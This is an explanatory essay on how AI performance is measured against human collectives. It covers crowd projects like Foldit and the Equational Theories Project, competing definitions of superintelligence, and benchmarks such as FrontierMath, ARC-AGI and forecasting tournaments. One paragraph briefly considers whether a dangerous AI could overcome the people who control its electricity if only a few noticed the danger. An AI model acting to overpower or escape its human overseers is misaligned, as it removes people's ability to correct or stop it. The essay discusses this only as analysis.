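Participants in the early Polymath projects had to check one another's arguments by reading them. That limits a project's size, because experts have only so much time to check the work of people they don't know. In September 2024, Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, partly to see what would happen if a computer did the checking.

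The project studied 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as the commutative law, x∘y = y∘x, where ∘ is any operation that combines two things into one. For every ordered pair of laws, participants asked whether the first implies the second, which made about 22 million questions (4,694 × 4,693).

Some of these questions have short answers. For example, rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law, (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z). Let x∘y be the winner between x and y. The operation is commutative because the order of the two moves doesn't affect which one wins. But (rock∘paper)∘scissors = paper∘scissors = scissors, while rock∘(paper∘scissors) = rock∘scissors = rock. One counterexample like this can settle many questions at once, because it shows that no law it satisfies implies any law it breaks.

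Contributors wrote their answers in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anyone could pick a task from a public list and submit a solution. The organisers still had to make sure that each formal statement matched what they intended, but they didn't need to know the contributor or follow the proof. Within about three weeks, fewer than a thousand of the 22 million questions remained open. The project finished checking its answers in April 2025.

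Automated theorem provers and computer searches answered most of the questions, so a skilled programmer working alone could have answered many of them. People had to invent unusual operations to answer the last few hundred, and different people solved different ones. As with labelling photographs, the group's result was the sum of its members' work. Computers checked the contributions, which kept the result reliable even when contributors were amateurs or used AI tools that sometimes made mistakes.

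### Folding proteins as a game

Foldit, a game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008, uses a score in much the same way. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Players pull, twist and shake a partly folded chain on the screen. The game awards more points for shapes with lower estimated energy, because proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. Players don't need to know any biochemistry, and most have no training in it.

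Foldit players can work alone or in teams, pass on a half-finished shape, and share "recipes", small programs that carry out a series of adjustments. Everyone can see immediately from the score whether a change has helped. This makes the right answer unusually easy to demonstrate, so a newcomer with a better shape doesn't have to persuade anybody.

In 2010 Seth Cooper and colleagues compared Foldit players with Rosetta, the leading prediction program, which also supplies the game's scoring. They used ten proteins whose structures scientists had worked out but not yet published. The players' best shapes were more accurate than Rosetta's for five proteins, about equally accurate for three and less accurate for two. Players did best when the protein chain needed a large rearrangement. They could see that part of the chain was in the wrong place and accept a worse score for a while to move it,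 whereas the program tended to get stuck.

This Foldit comparison is between many players and one program, and the players could use the program's tools inside the game. It doesn't compare the crowd with its best player, who may have been a different person for each protein.

A result from 2011 gives better evidence that players gained from building on one another's work. Scientists had tried for more than a decade to find the structure of a protein-cutting enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. They had X-ray measurements of the enzyme, but needed a roughly correct model of its shape to interpret them. Firas Khatib and colleagues gave Foldit players three weeks to produce one. A member of a team called the Contenders made a promising model, and two other members improved it in turn. The last version was accurate enough for the scientists to work out the structure.

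The X-ray data provided an independent check, since a badly wrong model would not have fitted them. The game's score could not have done this alone, because it only estimates a protein's energy and a wrong shape can score well. A quick check helps a crowd only where it is reliable, and the World Team's computers were not reliable in the queen ending.

Players later designed new proteins from scratch. At first they exploited weaknesses in the scoring and produced designs that would not have worked, so the researchers changed the rules. In 2019 Brian Koepnick and colleagues reported laboratory tests of 146 player designs. They found that 56 folded into stable structures, including a type of fold that nobody had seen in nature. They worked out the detailed structures of four, and all closely matched the players' models. The researchers chose which designs to test, so the 38% success rate describes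 the players' more promising work.

AI has since overtaken people at predicting protein structures, Foldit's original task. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory methods, and by 2022 its public database held more than 200 million predicted structures. Foldit's organisers moved further towards protein design and gave players access to AlphaFold to test their ideas. Other AI programs now design proteins too. The 2010 comparison therefore shows how people did against the software of that time.

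### Dividing, checking and combining the work

These projects all split a large problem into pieces that people could attempt separately, but checked and combined the pieces in different ways.

| Project | Typical contribution | How others checked it | Who combined the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov versus the World | A line of chess analysis | Looking for a refutation, often with a computer | Krush, followed by a vote |
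| Early Polymath projects | A short mathematical comment | Reading it | Gowers, Tao and other leaders |
| Equational Theories Project | A proof or counterexample | Running Lean | Maintainers and software |
| Foldit | A folded shape | The game's score, then laboratory data | Players, then researchers |

The time it takes to check each suggestion largely determines how many people can usefully take part. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to assess each suggestion and one suggestion in a hundred is good. Finding a good one then takes nearly 17 hours on average, and inviting more people only lengthens the queue. If a computer can reject the other 99 in a few seconds, a project can accept suggestions from anybody.

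Combining the results is harder to automate when the pieces depend on one another. Software could join millions of separate answers about algebraic laws, but in a Polymath proof somebody had to notice when a comment about one part solved a difficulty in another. Krush, Gowers and Tao combined other people's ideas while also contributing their own. Someone in that role needs enough skill to recognise a good suggestion and enough standing for others to accept their decisions, and may have to do the work every day for months.

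These features may be less important than they seem, because people mostly study projects that succeeded. Suppose a hundred groups start open collaborations, all with a forum and a respected leader, and ten succeed by luck. Anyone who examines only those ten will find a forum and a leader every time, even if neither made a difference. The leaders of the real projects also chose problems they expected to suit a crowd, so the same methods might do much worse on problems chosen at random.

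Failures reveal more about what a collaboration needs than successes do. The Polymath project on the Erdős discrepancy problem had a public forum, computer experiments that people could divide among themselves, and both Gowers and Tao as participants, but it stalled because nobody had the missing idea.

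## What "all of humanity combined" assumes about coordination

Some definitions of superintelligence require an AI to outperform all of humanity combined, but nobody has ever set all of humanity to work on one task. The phrase can mean several opponents of very different strength. The table describes five of them, using the example of proving a particular mathematical conjecture.

| Opponent | Who works on the conjecture |
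|---|---|
| Best individual | The mathematician with the best record in the field, working alone |
| Best existing organisation | The strongest university department or research institute |
| Realised collective | Everyone who has in fact tried, with whatever time, money and interest they had |
| Expert group set to the task | Ten thousand mathematicians who do nothing else for ten years |
| Everyone, perfectly coordinated | All eight billion people, each doing whatever helps most and sharing everything they know |

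The realised collective is what humanity has achieved with its actual attention, incentives and institutions. The last two rows describe idealised collectives, or what people could achieve if somebody set them to the task and organised them well.

A realised collective can be weaker than one person, since some mathematical questions are open only because nobody has spent an afternoon on them. Before the Equational Theories Project, a program that answered the project's questions about algebraic laws would have beaten all human work on them. Volunteers with computers then settled nearly all of those questions within about three weeks. An AI that solves a problem no human has solved has therefore beaten the realised collective, but this is evidence about an idealised one only if many capable people had tried hard to solve it.

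How dangerous an AI would be also depends on which people it faces. One that outthinks every individual may still lose to billions of people who control its electricity. But it wouldn't need to outthink all of them if only a small part of humanity noticed the danger and acted together. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* suggests that an AI might have to match a large research institute to improve itself. To have a real influence on human life, the comment adds, it might have to outperform all the science of the past hundred years, and work 10 to 100 times faster.

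### Google DeepMind's ten-year expert group

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mostly at Google DeepMind, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. An ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so the comparison can be between two groups.

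To make the bar more concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single task with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI has to outperform such groups reliably and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time, which would be one year. Ten thousand people working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour, the equivalent of 2,500 40-year careers.

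The speed requirement can't apply literally to every task. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years can't be finished in six months, however intelligent the researchers are, and Genewein and colleagues accept that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for experiments. But the size of the group hardly matters for a long chain of reasoning. In ten years, ten thousand experts can't do more than ten years of thinking in sequence, so a mind as good as the best of them but ten times as fast could match them in a year.

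In a footnote, they define the collective as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire population could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". On each task the bar is therefore

Bar = the higher of (best individual, best group of any size)

Under this definition, a collective can't perform worse than its best member, because it can leave out anyone who would only get in the way. In chess, for example, ten thousand grandmasters who can't agree on a move can let the strongest of them play the game.

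This removes process loss from the bar by definition, but how much it removes depends on what "well-coordinated" means. In the earlier example, where everyone spends 1% of their time keeping in touch with each colleague, a hundred people do the work of one. Cutting the group to fifty, the best size, raises the bar to the work of about 25 people, but the fifty still lose about half their time to communication. If good coordination removes that loss too, a hundred people do the work of a hundred, and the bar is about four times as high. Genewein and colleagues don't say which kind of coordination they mean.

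Somebody also has to know who the best individual is and how large the group should be. "The best that they could achieve" makes sense as a standard only if it means the typical result for people who choose their methods before they know the outcome. The thousand mathematicians in the earlier example had a 63% chance of finding a proof between them. If lucky outcomes counted, they would always succeed, because any of them might find the proof, and an AI could at most match them.

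### Why the bar has a date

Human performance rises as people get better tools and textbooks, so a standard based on it would keep rising unless it were tied to a date. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by fixing the technology at 2010 and the time at ten years, which they judge too short for the group to build a superintelligence.

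The group may still have enough time to build something narrower. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, only six years after the cut-off, though its builders had faster chips than anyone had in 2010. The cut-off determines which tools the experts start with but leaves open what they may build. If they may invent tools, their best plan for a board game is to spend a few years writing a program. Even if they may use only what existed in 2010, they still have chess programs, which were already stronger than any person.

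The date also makes the comparison impossible to run, because today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. The closest evidence comes from problems that whole fields worked on during those years. That evidence sets only a lower limit, since a better-organised field might have got further.

### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also consider a different test, which they call "human obsolescence". A system passes if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people:

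Score of system and people together ≈ score of system alone

This test is harder to pass than beating the group. Suppose an AI's forecasts have a typical error of 1, a human crowd's have a typical error of 3, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. A combined forecast that gives the AI a weight of 90% and the crowd 10% has a typical error of 0.95, so people still help a little. On additive tasks they can help a lot. If an AI labels a billion photographs a day, a million people labeling 500 each would add half a billion more, even though each person is much slower than the AI.

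The test has its own coordination problem. A system that works badly with people would also score no better with them than alone, even if they knew things it didn't. To tell whether people are obsolete or the teamwork is poor, a tester would have to find the best way for the system and people to work together, which is no easier than finding the best way to organise ten thousand experts.

Genewein and colleagues prefer the first bar. They note that the second could be much higher if people can use AI to extend their abilities, and that it could be misunderstood. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, somebody would still have to use the ASI to produce things people find worthwhile.

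### Whether superintelligence already exists

People already work in groups of thousands, and some writers conclude from this that superintelligence is nothing new. *The other superintelligence* argues that human groups have all the key properties of a hypothetical superintelligent AI and already control individuals through laws and cultural norms. But control is weak evidence of intelligence, since a traffic jam also controls how people move and has no intelligence.

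Having similar goals doesn't make two systems equally capable either. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) agrees with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang that capitalism and a hypothetical superintelligence would both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. But it puts evolution in the same category, and evolution needs thousands of generations to do what an engineer might do in a week.

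Genewein and colleagues give a better reason to treat civilisation as the real unit of intelligence. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even with all the right books. The best individual's achievements are therefore partly collective. A physicist with a salary, a library and other people's papers would be much harder to outperform than the same physicist on a desert island, so even the height of a bar based on one person depends on how much of civilisation that person is allowed to use.

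In his 1998 article *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded existing groups such as companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, he wrote, but they aren't intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That is true only if the community has to answer collectively. Under DeepMind's rule, it could nominate its best conversationalist and do as well as that person.

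Bostrom later described a "collective superintelligence" made of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* summarises his condition: the system must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Present-day humanity can't qualify because it is itself a current system, though Bostrom suggests that it comes close by Pleistocene standards.

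Bostrom's standard requires a new system to beat a collective as it actually exists by a vast margin, while DeepMind's requires it to reliably beat an idealised, well-organised one. So if people found a far better way to organise themselves, they could in principle become a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense without any AI. They could not meet DeepMind's standard that way, because it already assumes they are well organised.

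Other definitions leave coordination out. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes full AGI as the intelligence that large collections of top experts would have "if combined", and superintelligence as something beyond that. It suggests picturing full AGI as the ten most capable people you know wrapped into one. Ten separate people are a weaker opponent than that single mind because they have to explain things to one another, and the one who knows the crucial fact may never mention it.

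### Why companies are good at aircraft and bad at strategy

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, considers companies task by task. It imagines a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could choose its strongest player, but would probably not play far above that person's level. Boeing, however, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. A company still can't think faster than its employees, because speed doesn't add up across people. The Go example assumes that Microsoft's employees would play the game themselves instead of writing a program to play it, so the result again depends on which tools are permitted.

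Arbital argues that big-picture strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Its reasons are that nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgement, and that outsiders can often see a better plan than the company's own. A comment on the AI Impacts page adds that share prices commonly rise when a company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors already knew was a mistake. Such cases show that companies make avoidable errors, but they don't show that the smartest employee would have made fewer.

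This view of strategy seems to carry over into Arbital's definition of superintelligence. Its article *Superintelligent* calls a machine "strongly superhuman" in a domain if it is better than all humans by a significant margin, which could mean better than each human or better than all of them together. For estimates, the article explicitly requires that no person or group can predict the machine's errors, for example that it will undercount the hydrogen atoms in the Sun by 10%. For plans, it requires only that no human can think of a better one. This difference doesn't matter if groups can't plan better than their best member. But they can when the plan is as large as the design of an airliner, so a machine might plan better than every individual engineer without planning better than Boeing.

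AI Impacts itself puts more weight on the strengths of groups. It lists ways groups can outperform individuals, such as specialising, teaching one another and rejecting bad suggestions, and seven experiments in which they mostly did. However, most of those experiments compared groups with individuals in general, not with the best individual, and in one from 1938, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

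### How much better people could be organised

How far the realised collective falls short of the idealised one depends on what holds people back now. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued about this in *Superintelligence 5*. One member had counted the advances on four lists of important discoveries, and reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the total had hardly changed. The member blamed organisation, arguing that each scientist can read only so many papers, so scientists in a growing field miss most of its good work, and that solving this problem would transform science.

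The counts are weak evidence because people who compile lists of great discoveries may choose a similar number for each period, which would keep the counts constant whatever scientists achieved. Another member, who had worked on the material graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking flawless layers of different materials, placing wires at exact points on them and then destroying the surface underneath.

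If poor organisation is the main obstacle, ten thousand well-coordinated experts would be far stronger than any real field of that size. An AI could then outperform today's scientists by reading every paper and still fall short of DeepMind's standard. If the main obstacle is instead that the remaining problems are harder, good organisation would help much less, and an AI that clearly outperformed real scientists would also be close to meeting DeepMind's standard.

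### What a usable bar has to state

Two people can agree that an AI must beat "humanity combined" and still disagree about whether it has. To avoid this, they need to settle six conditions in advance. DeepMind's definition covers the first three fairly well but hardly covers the others.

| Condition | What DeepMind's definition specifies |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | Tens of thousands of experts, recruited from the whole population |
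| How long they have | Ten years, on one task |
| Which tools they may use | Those of 2010, with no stated budget |
| How they communicate | Only that they are well coordinated |
| Who picks the answer | Nothing |
| Whether they may prepare | Nothing, except that they are already experts |

Who takes part depends on whether people are chosen for talent and then trained, or chosen from those already trained. If talent follows a bell curve, the ten thousand most talented of eight billion people are all at least 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. But many of them will never have studied the subject, so the ten thousand most talented people who have studied it are less talented on average.

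Allowing preparation could let talented but untrained people contribute. If a subject takes five years to learn and the ten years include training, these newcomers have only five years left for the task. A group that may prepare before the ten years begin is much stronger, and on some tasks it could do nearly all the work beforehand.

Whether an organisation outperforms an individual can depend on the time limit. With only a minute to act, an organisation is often no better than whichever member happens to be present. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can react in seconds, about as fast as anyone guarding their own gum. The company's intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to develop.

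How people communicate and how they choose an answer matter most when good answers are hard to recognise. A thousand mathematicians who can only vote on a proof would be a much weaker opponent for an AI than the same thousand with a computer that checks proofs.

### Four tasks under three assumptions

The next table compares collectives with the best individual, meaning the person with the best past record. Both get the same time and tools. Nobody may use AI or chess programs, and the chess players have a day for each move. Cells marked "inference" are inferred from smaller groups or from the arithmetic of how contributions combine, because nobody has observed such a collective.

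| Task | As people coordinate now | Ten thousand experts for ten years | Everyone, perfectly coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating next year's economic output | Above | Above (inference) | Far above (inference) |
| Playing chess | Near | Above (inference) | Far above (inference) |
| Proving a theorem | Above | Above (inference) | Far above if the proof splits into parts, otherwise above (inference) |
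| Designing and building an airliner | Far above | Far above | Far above (inference) |

In practice, averaging forecasts of economic output is only modestly more accurate than relying on forecasters chosen for their record. Ten thousand experts could collect better data than one, but they would probably still share many of their errors. With perfect coordination, every firm and household could reveal its plans, or they could all agree on next year's output and then produce it, leaving only surprises such as droughts to predict. Such an agreement would not help them estimate the weight of an ox, because agreeing on a weight doesn't change it.

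Kasparov's narrow win over the World Team at chess is consistent with a group playing about as well as its best member, though it is only one game. With a day per move, a group of experts should have some advantage over a lone player, because it could divide up the possible replies and catch more blunders. With only a minute per move, it would have to rely on its strongest player.

With perfect coordination, people could run a chess program by hand without anyone needing to play well, though it is debatable whether that would still be human chess. If eight billion people each assessed one position an hour for eight hours, they would cover 64 billion positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes.

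A theorem may be proved by someone nobody would have picked as the best mathematician, as when Yitang Zhang proved his result on prime gaps. In such cases, humanity as it actually coordinates achieves more than its best member. Ten thousand experts could try more approaches, but they might all lack the same idea. Perfect coordination would let them combine the ideas they already had, though they would still have to wait for a new one. On the Erdős discrepancy problem, for example, perfectly coordinated mathematicians would not have needed a chance blog comment to connect the Polymath project's work with newer mathematics.

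The airliner is the only task with direct evidence in two columns. Manufacturers already build aircraft that no individual could. The Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people at its peak, came close to an idealised collective by landing people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Such projects can waste a lot of effort on meetings, rework and faulty handovers and still achieve far more than one engineer, who would not finish an airliner in a lifetime.

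## How AI has been measured against groups of people

Researchers have compared AI with teams of mathematicians, members of the public, professional forecasters and the pooled records of people who play a computer game, but nobody has tested an AI against ten thousand coordinated experts. Each comparison needs a human score, and the same people can get very different scores depending on how their results are combined.

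### Eight teams of mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems, with internet access but no AI. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading AI system on FrontierMath, solved five of the 23 problems (22%).

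| How the human score is built | Score | Problems solved | o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 | Slightly ahead |
| Best team | 26% | 6 | Slightly behind |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 | Clearly behind |

The average probably understates human performance, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields. The bottom row overstates it, because people get eight attempts at each problem and the AI gets only one. Epoch AI estimated that human performance is between the two, at about 20–30%.

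Pooling the teams' answers nearly doubled their score, but pooling would have raised it to about 81% if every problem had been equally hard and the teams had succeeded independently. Most problems must have been either solvable by several teams or too hard for all of them. Pooling AI models would have helped even less, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini-medium. At least one human team had also solved each of those five.

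The competition used a different mix of problems from the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for difficulty, the human scores rose to about 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams together. The same adjustment gave o4-mini-medium 37%, but it had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human figures may be much too high as well.

AI soon passed even the higher figure, at least when researchers pooled the models' answers too. By October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, AI models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once. In January 2026 Epoch AI introduced a benchmark of problems that professional mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve, so the human score starts at zero however individual results are combined.

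### What "solvable by humans" means

The ARC-AGI tests use abstract puzzles that need little prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, the test-taker explores small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who tried the games in San Francisco. It concludes that humans can solve all 135 games, meaning that at least two people beat each one, usually out of about ten who tried.

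People completed only 145 of their 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 games whose results are public. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did.

The 100% figure is also partly a result of ARC Prize removing or revising games that proved too difficult. A game that each person has a 20% chance of beating would have at least two winners among ten players 62% of the time. With fifty players, it would almost always have at least two, so whether a game counts as solvable depends on the size of the panel.

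The published human scores for the three versions of the test describe different things.

| Test | Human score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person who attempted all 100 private tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | A panel, counting each task that a few people solved |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | A panel, counting each game that at least two people beat |

The second row makes ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people than its predecessor, although its designers meant it to be harder. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* uses the test's own technical paper to argue that the human score should be lower, at about 53%. It also notes that this figure is flawed because participants had 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of tasks, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. ARC-AGI-3 had similar incentives, with 90-minute sessions and a $5 bonus for each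 game solved.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. This is far above the human score of 53% but below the human score of 100%, so whether AI has overtaken people on this test depends on which of the two scores it is compared with.

ARC-AGI-3 scores AI by how few actions it needs compared with the median player on each level. People who never finished a level presumably don't count towards its median, which would make the median player better than the typical participant. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but then a single lucky run could set the standard for a level.

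GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, has reached 100% on this measure, but only with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. With the standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 81.2%. Preserving the reasoning seems closer to the conditions people play under, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. An earlier version of Astra had already used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

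AI has therefore matched a panel of the general public on these games and outperformed its typical member. The panel's members played alone and had no special training, so the result is only weak evidence of how AI would compare with a group of experts.

### Ten forecasters and ten bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters. It combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones. Metaculus selects the ten bots on the AI team by their performance on a separate set of questions, so the selection doesn't depend on the results being compared.

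*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

The professionals look stronger when ranked individually than as a team. In the spring, nine of the ten finished above every bot, even though the teams were almost level. In the summer, only four did. The spring ranking added up points over all 99 questions, which counted against bots that skipped some. One bot answered only 71 but averaged more points per question than six of the professionals. It may have answered easier questions. Metaculus ranks by total score to reduce the effect of luck.

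Combining forecasts also helped the bots. In the spring, the best bot alone scored 4.5 points below the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about two points below it. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored 12 points below the professionals, because the weaker bots added more error than they cancelled.

A tie with ten professionals suggests that AI would also come close to matching a large crowd, because forecasters share errors that averaging in more people doesn't remove. But these tournaments don't test what a well-organised group could do beyond averaging its members' opinions, such as sending people to collect data, interview officials or build better models.

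ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the two were probably equally accurate. On some of the questions, however, forecasters see the current prediction market price. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters with those prices and found that 442 did worse and none demonstrably did better. A market price is a pooled forecast, so an AI can match superforecasters on these questions without improving on the crowd's estimate.

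### A decade of players' records

TIS-100 is a computer game in which players write tiny programs, trying to use as little time and as few processors and instructions as possible. Improving one score often worsens another, so a public leaderboard records the best trade-offs players have found over about ten years. Because the game checks every program, the leaderboard combines the players' best work with almost no process loss, making it an unusually clear record of a realised collective.

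Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 AI models the game's manual but not the leaderboard. Each model had one attempt of 10 to 45 minutes at each of 55 puzzles. Together, the models found 133 new trade-offs on 18 of the 55 puzzles, including three outright speed records.

Within days, players had improved on most of the models' programs. So the old records were not the limit of what people could do, even though hobbyists had competed over them for years. But the players had the models' programs to start from, and Wincon's test can't show whether they would have found the same improvements without them.

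### Open problems

In 2026 AI also beat the realised collective on some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how evenly prime numbers are spread. Faisal credits the proof to Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a set of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice.

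Computer scientists had also long assumed that no method could solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, substantially faster than the standard one, which takes about n² steps for n numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the steps if everything else is equal, but it disproves the hypothesis that the exponent could not be lowered by any fixed amount.

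What we can infer from these results about an idealised collective depends partly on how hard people had tried to solve the problems. Generations of leading mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and since 2000 there had been a million-dollar prize for a proof. But they mostly worked alone or in small groups, and many others probably avoided a problem that could take up a whole career. Much of the work on 3SUM assumed the 3SUM hypothesis in order to show that other problems were hard, rather than testing whether it was true.

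Open problems are also a biased test, because people have already removed the ones they could solve. Suppose a group of experts and an AI both have a 10% chance of solving each of a thousand problems, independently of one another. The experts go first and solve about 100. The remaining 900 are the open problems, and the AI solves about 90 of them. The AI therefore beats the experts by about 90 to zero on the open problems, although the two are equally able.

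A fairer comparison would use problems that neither side has seen, and would count failures, which usually don't make the news, as well as successes. If an AI solved nearly every problem on a varied list chosen in advance, it would be hard to argue that a better-organised group of people would have done as well. A few celebrated solutions are weaker evidence, though each further one, especially in a new field, makes that argument less likely to be right.

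People also contributed to these results. An internal Anthropic model produced the original 3SUM proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. Since the proof already existed, the model deserves most of the credit for beating earlier researchers. Alpöge worked with Claude to produce the Riemann proof itself, so the winner in that case was a person and an AI together. Nobody has shown how far either would have got alone.

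All of these proofs also drew on mathematics that people had developed over centuries. That doesn't count against the AI in this comparison, because ten thousand experts could use the same mathematics.

An AI that solves open problems may still do poorly at other tasks. The model that solved the cycle double cover conjecture at first scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which compared it with members of the public playing simple games. OpenAI tripled the score by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning. The software around the model had caused much of the problem, but under a definition that requires an AI to win at virtually every task, such failures count until somebody fixes them.

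### Long projects by large organisations

None of these tests resembles a project like designing an airliner, which takes thousands of people several years. The mathematicians at MIT worked for about 180 hours in total, and the ARC-AGI-3 players for about 690 if each attended one session. The ten thousand experts Google DeepMind imagines would work for about 200 million hours over ten years, roughly 300,000 times the ARC-AGI-3 total. They would also have to divide the work and share what they learned, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 players worked alone.

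A few experiments have begun to put AI in charge of a whole organisation. The technology site Paktechstan reported in December 2026 that AI agents ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours and every business lost money. Three days is a very short trial, and many businesses run by people also lose money at first.

A direct comparison would be easiest in software, where an AI needs no factory. A team of AI agents and a company with a thousand engineers could each receive the same specification and budget and a year to finish, and independent testers could judge the results. The engineers would have to work without AI for the whole year, which few companies would now agree to.
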